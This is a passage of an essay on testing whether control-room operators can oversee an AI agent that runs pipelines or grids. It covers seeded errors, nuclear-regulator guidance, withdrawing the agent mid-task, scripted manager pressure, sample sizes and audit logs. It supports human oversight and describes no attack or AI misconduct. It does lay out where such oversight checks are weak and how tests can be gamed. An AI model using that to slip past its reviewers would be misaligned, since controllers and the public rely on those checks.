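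The NRC says the people running the test should never have been on the design team, though they may work for the same organisation. By the same reasoning, an agent's vendor should not choose the seeded errors or mark the results. The NRC also tells companies not to pick crews for their good performance or use people who took part in earlier evaluations. Participants should get the same training as other staff and no coaching on the chosen scenarios.

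The NRC warns against using too many test scenarios that can only end well, are easy to run or follow a textbook accident, and it wants some that no procedure fully covers. Its example is a leaking tube in a reactor's steam generator when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal the leak have failed. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and level, which could have other causes. The Marshall controllers faced much the same problem when they had to tell a ruptured pipe from column separation.

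The company should also vary the type of error. In Becker and colleagues' letter searches, eye tracking suggested that practice drew people's attention to items resembling the letter they had practised on most, without making them inspect more of the display.

A controller's hit rate could therefore rise from one test to the next even if the controller gets no better at catching other types of error. The company should report results for each type separately and save some types for later tests.

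### Three comparisons under four conditions

Time and workload affect review, so the test should vary both. In the fictional leak, the controller has seven minutes to approve the whole plan, or 21 if the agent may stop the pumps by itself. The company could run each version once on a quiet console and once with phone calls and alarms from another pipeline. A correct rejection that arrives after the deadline should count as a miss, because the oil will have reached the river.

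NUREG-0711 also calls for test conditions that a company might overlook: a sudden burst of signals after a quiet period, a sudden lull after sustained heavy work and, where possible, night shifts and repetitive tasks. A controller who has approved pump adjustments for five hours and then gets a leak alarm would face several of these conditions at once.

The test should compare the control-room operator alone, the agent alone and the two together. Wenskovitch and colleagues made part of this comparison in a replica of a power-grid control room. Their participant worked through seven scenarios, at three levels of difficulty, both with and without the AI tool, and never saw the same scenario twice in one day.

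The researchers recorded how long each solution took, how much of the grid the participant changed and how far the equipment remained outside its limits. The last two measures are useful because a grid problem can have several good solutions, and a test that accepted only the agent's solution would penalize a system operator who had found a better one. But the researchers didn't score the tool on its own. People can also still remember a scenario when it is repeated on another day, so matched pairs of scenarios would be safer.

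Scoring the agent alone matters because a good result for the pair may owe nothing to the person. Suppose each version faces 200 comparable cases:

| | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Controller alone | 170 |
| Agent alone | 190 |
| Controller reviewing the agent | 188 |

The agent made ten errors, and the controller caught six of them, a hit rate of 60 per cent. The controller also overturned eight correct proposals, a false rejection rate of about 4 per cent. Wrong outcomes therefore rose from ten with the agent alone to 12 with review, so the share of errors removed is minus 20 per cent. A company could easily miss this and declare the review a success if it compared the pair only with the controller alone, because the pair did much better.

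This alone does not justify removing the controller, because the six errors could have caused spills, while the eight mistaken rejections might each have stopped pumping for ten minutes. The company should weight outcomes by their consequences and choose the weights before it sees the results.

Testers should also wait until the end to tell operators whether their answers were right. Caruso and colleagues describe several studies in which people became reluctant to report rare targets when they got this feedback after every answer, but not when they got none. The simulator should still show the natural consequences of each action, such as pressure settling after a good adjustment, because operators constantly get that kind of feedback in a control room.

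### Taking the agent away

Someone who reviews an agent well may still struggle to run the equipment without it. The company should therefore withdraw the agent partway through some scenarios, sometimes with a warning and sometimes without. CISA and its partners want companies' safety and incident procedures to cover AI failures, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. Withdrawing the agent during a drill tests whether those procedures work.

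Testers learn the most by withdrawing the agent halfway through a job. On the fictional pipeline, the agent might stop after it has shut down the pumps and closed valve 6, while valve 7 is still open. The tester can then pause the simulator and ask the controller which pumps are running, what the agent last changed and what it was about to do. After restarting the simulator, the tester records how long the controller takes to make the first correct move and whether the pressure stays within limits. A second crew that has run the line by hand all evening can face the same fault. If the second crew recovers much faster, the company can use the difference to estimate how much awareness its controllers lose when the agent does the work.

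Nuclear regulators have had to decide how much time to allow for this sort of manual action. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 damaged the cables of redundant safety equipment, new rules required plants to separate such cables, for example with fire barriers. In the 1990s one common barrier material proved inadequate. Instead of replacing the material, some plants relied, without the regulator's approval, on staff to operate equipment by hand during a fire. A company that cites a controller's sign-off as a reason to leave out an automatic trip is similarly relying on a person in place of a built-in safeguard.

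NUREG-1852, published by the NRC in 2007, sets out what a plant must show before it can rely on people to act in time. The plant calculates how long it has before the harm occurs, then has at least one established crew, selected at random, demonstrate the whole response, including the diagnosis. If the crew finishes within that time, the action is *feasible*. To count as *reliable*, the action must also leave time to spare for differences between crews and for problems a drill leaves out, such as a locked door, a stiff valve wheel or a faulty radio.

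An exercise for a rule the NRC later abandoned suggested doubling the demonstrated time. If a controller in a takeover drill needs nine minutes to decide about the valves, the company would allow 18, which fits within the 21 available. If the decision takes 12 minutes, the company would have to allow 24, and the drill would fail. The NRC presents the factor of two as an illustration and says plants need not always use it. Doubling seems a sensible starting point for a control room, provided the company can explain any smaller margin.

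NUREG-1852 mainly tests whether people can finish in time, but a controller can reach the wrong diagnosis well within the deadline. The NRC also concedes that its pass-or-fail method may not work when people have only tens of minutes for a complicated action. Many of the decisions that companies would most like to leave to a controller are complicated and allow only that much time.

The NRC expects plants to repeat demonstrations of complex actions, such as those with many alarms or an ambiguous situation, until every crew has taken part. If a crew fails, the NRC expects the plant to change the task or its conditions, or to stop relying on people and protect the equipment some other way. A pipeline company could add takeover drills to the simulator or tabletop exercises that US rules already require.

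### Refusing the manager and stopping the line

A controller who rejects a bad proposal from software may still give in when a manager supports it. This can be tested too, because NUREG-0711 has testers play people outside the control room from a script. At 2:13 a.m., a tester playing the operations manager could phone the controller, say that the agent has traced the alarm to the recalibrated meter and that the refinery is short of crude, and ask the controller to keep pumping. The correct response is to stop the pumps, because the pressure gauge still points to a leak.

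This scenario also tests the company's written procedures, because PHMSA leaves it to the company to say what a controller who disagrees with a manager should do. If nobody can write down the right answer before the test, a controller on night shift is unlikely to find it in two minutes.

Other scenarios should test whether people will stop when no single proposal is obviously wrong. If the company has a ten-minute shutdown rule like Enbridge's, a tester can give the controller several plausible explanations, none of which accounts for all the readings, and see whether the pumps stop in time. On a railway, a manager might press a dispatcher to let a late freight train into a work zone that the crew has not released. On a grid, an operator may have to decide whether to black out a suburb while a supervisor asks for five more minutes.

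Some of these callers should be right. Otherwise controllers could pass by refusing every request, and they would learn a bad habit. In one version, a technician at the pipe confirms that the gauge has failed and that there is no oil on the ground.

The NRC notes that a test may lack the conflict between production and safety found in a working plant. A scripted telephone call supplies some of that pressure, but nobody in a simulator loses a bonus or faces an angry customer. So the company should also check what happened to the last few people who stopped the line in good faith. If one of them was reprimanded, high simulator scores would be much less reassuring.

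### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose a reviewer misses each seeded error with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of catching one is 1 − *p*, and the chance of catching all of *n* errors is

(1 − p)^n

A reviewer who misses 10 per cent of errors has a 4.7 per cent chance (0.9^29) of catching 29 out of 29, and one who misses more has a smaller chance. Catching all 29 therefore supports a miss rate below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Twenty-eight errors are not quite enough, since 0.9^28 is 5.2 per cent.

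For a miss rate of 5 per cent, 0.95^59 is 4.8 per cent and 0.95^58 is 5.1 per cent, so the test needs 59 errors. The same reasoning gives the number needed if the company allows one miss:

| Miss rate the test should rule out | Errors needed with no misses | Errors needed with one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

The company must set the number of errors and the permitted misses before the test. If it plans 29 errors, sees one miss and then adds 17 more errors to try to pass under the column that permits one miss, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds. The same is true if the company repeats a failed test until the controller passes.

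Splitting 59 errors across four combinations of time and workload leaves about 15 for each, and catching all 15 supports only a claim that the miss rate is below about 18 per cent. To claim a miss rate below 5 per cent for a busy controller with seven minutes, a company needs 59 errors in that condition alone.

A test with realistically rare errors takes a long time. If 3 per cent of proposals were wrong, a controller would have to review about 1,970 to meet 59 wrong ones, which would take 131 hours at four minutes each. If half were wrong, the test would take about eight hours, but the controller would learn to expect errors. A company could run the short test to find out whether its controllers can recognise the errors, and a longer one with a lower error rate to find out whether they do so when they expect none. The longer test could run over several months of ordinary training.

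The arithmetic also holds only if the errors are independent. If a controller sees the same misread meter 59 times, the test mostly measures whether they remember it.

A perfect score from one crew may not apply to another, however many errors the first crew faced. In a company with six equally busy crews, five might catch every error while the sixth misses half. If the company tests one crew chosen at random, it will probably pick a good one, see it catch 59 errors out of 59 and conclude that fewer than 5 per cent of errors get through. That is true of the crew it tested, but across the whole company one error in 12, or about 8 per cent, gets through.

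Crews can differ in experience, fatigue, how well their members get on and how readily they contradict one another. The NRC advises giving each crew a similar range of scenarios and varying the order. It also recommends a margin for error in interpreting the results, because performance may vary more in real operations than in tests. Results from one company are even less likely to apply to another, which may have different screens, pipelines and attitudes to shutting down.

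Test results may not hold after a software update. NUREG-0711 calls for considering a new validation when a change alters people's tasks or workload, but not necessarily when the change is minor. A new AI model that makes different kinds of mistakes seems to need a new validation, even if the screen looks the same.

### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have tested security screeners for years by seeding errors into their live work. *Threat image projection* adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The system then displays a message telling the screener that the image was a test, and records whether they caught it. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

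*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a high average hit rate of 88 per cent at one European airport, and cites earlier studies with rates of about 80 and 90 per cent. But 51 screeners also rated 600 of the test images for the study, and their ratings suggest that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. An object might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, which is not a realistic way to hide it. Such problems affected 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with a bag.

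Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic. But they warn that screeners could learn to look for flaws in the images instead of weapons. Controllers could similarly learn to recognize seeded proposals if these always arrived on the hour or lacked the usual maintenance notes.

Screeners have done much worse in other tests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 88 per cent hit rate, because it comes from a different setting and may reflect more than a screener's eyesight. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives heard that undercover tests in September 2015 had exposed failures of technology and procedures as well as human error. The gap is still a reason not to treat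 the hit rate on artificial images as the chance of catching a real bomb.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some US airports had not sent complete test-image results to the national database. This limited the government's ability to use the results to improve training. In a related summary, GAO called the wider testing data on screeners incomplete and unreliable, and criticised the lack of analysis. The agency in charge of screening issued new procedures in October 2016. An operating company could have the same problem with its seeded-error tests if each control room kept its results in a separate spreadsheet.

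A control room can't safely copy the airport method. A screener who misses a false bomb only lets through an ordinary bag. In a control room, a false diagnosis can distract the controller from a real leak, even if a safeguard keeps false commands from reaching real valves. A controller who has seen many tests may also mistake a real warning for another test.

Companies should therefore keep seeded errors out of live control. CISA and its partners likewise recommend testing AI on separate systems before using it in production. To make the test more realistic, a company could have off-shift controllers review last month's proposals, with a few altered, on a disconnected console.

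Those controllers will know that they are taking a test. The NRC points out that participants may try harder because someone is watching, or may give the answers they think the testers want. It recommends standard instructions because testers can also give hints without meaning to. Even with standard instructions, people still know that they are in a simulator, so they will probably do better in the test than at work. A crew that misses many errors while being watched will probably do no better on an ordinary night, so a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one.

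### Can an outsider reconstruct the decision?

The last test needs no simulator. The company picks a past action at random and gives its logs to someone who was not involved. That person has to say who authorised the action, what the authorising person saw and how long they had to decide. For the valve closures in the fictional leak, the answers might look like this:

| Question | A log that passes | A log that fails |
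|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | A named controller, whose login matches the shift roster | A login that the agent and three controllers share |
| What did they see? | The draft, readings and warnings as the screen showed them | A summary that the agent wrote the next day |
| How long did they have? | Draft displayed at 2:11, decision due by 2:32, release at 2:18, with three minutes spent on a call about another pipeline | Only the time of release |

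The third question usually takes the most work. A release time shows when the controller decided, but not when the proposal appeared or what else was happening. With the times of all these events, the outsider can see that this controller had 21 minutes, used seven and spent at most four of those on the valves. If the log showed a release six seconds after a two-page plan appeared, it would be hard to believe that anyone had read the plan.

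CISA and its partners recommend an audit trail with the timestamps, inputs and outputs of an AI system. This would answer much of the second question, but what the agent received and produced may differ from what the controller saw. For example, a warning may have been at the bottom of a page that nobody scrolled down. The company needs a copy of the display, or enough data to rebuild it.

The log must also record the state of the equipment separately from what the operator's screen shows. On the Cambrian line, a display wrongly showed that the speed restrictions had loaded, so an accurate record of the signallers' screen would have repeated the error. An outsider with both records could see that the signallers had relied on false information, and would ask who was responsible for the display.

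The sample should include cases where people did not act, such as alarms they dismissed and countdowns they let expire. These leave no command in the SCADA log, so the company has to draw them from the alarm list and the agent's records. Even then the test will miss some failures. For example, a sample of FirstEnergy's alarms from the 2003 blackout would not have included the ones that never sounded.

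The arithmetic is the same as for seeded errors. If an outsider can fully reconstruct all 59 actions in a random sample from a large number, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of all the actions could not be fully reconstructed. The control room should not choose the sample, because its staff would naturally offer actions they remember as well documented.

The outsider should finish before speaking to the controller, because a controller who remembers the night can fill the gaps in a poor log. After a serious accident, that controller may have died, left the company or declined to answer questions, as several Olympic employees did after Bellingham.
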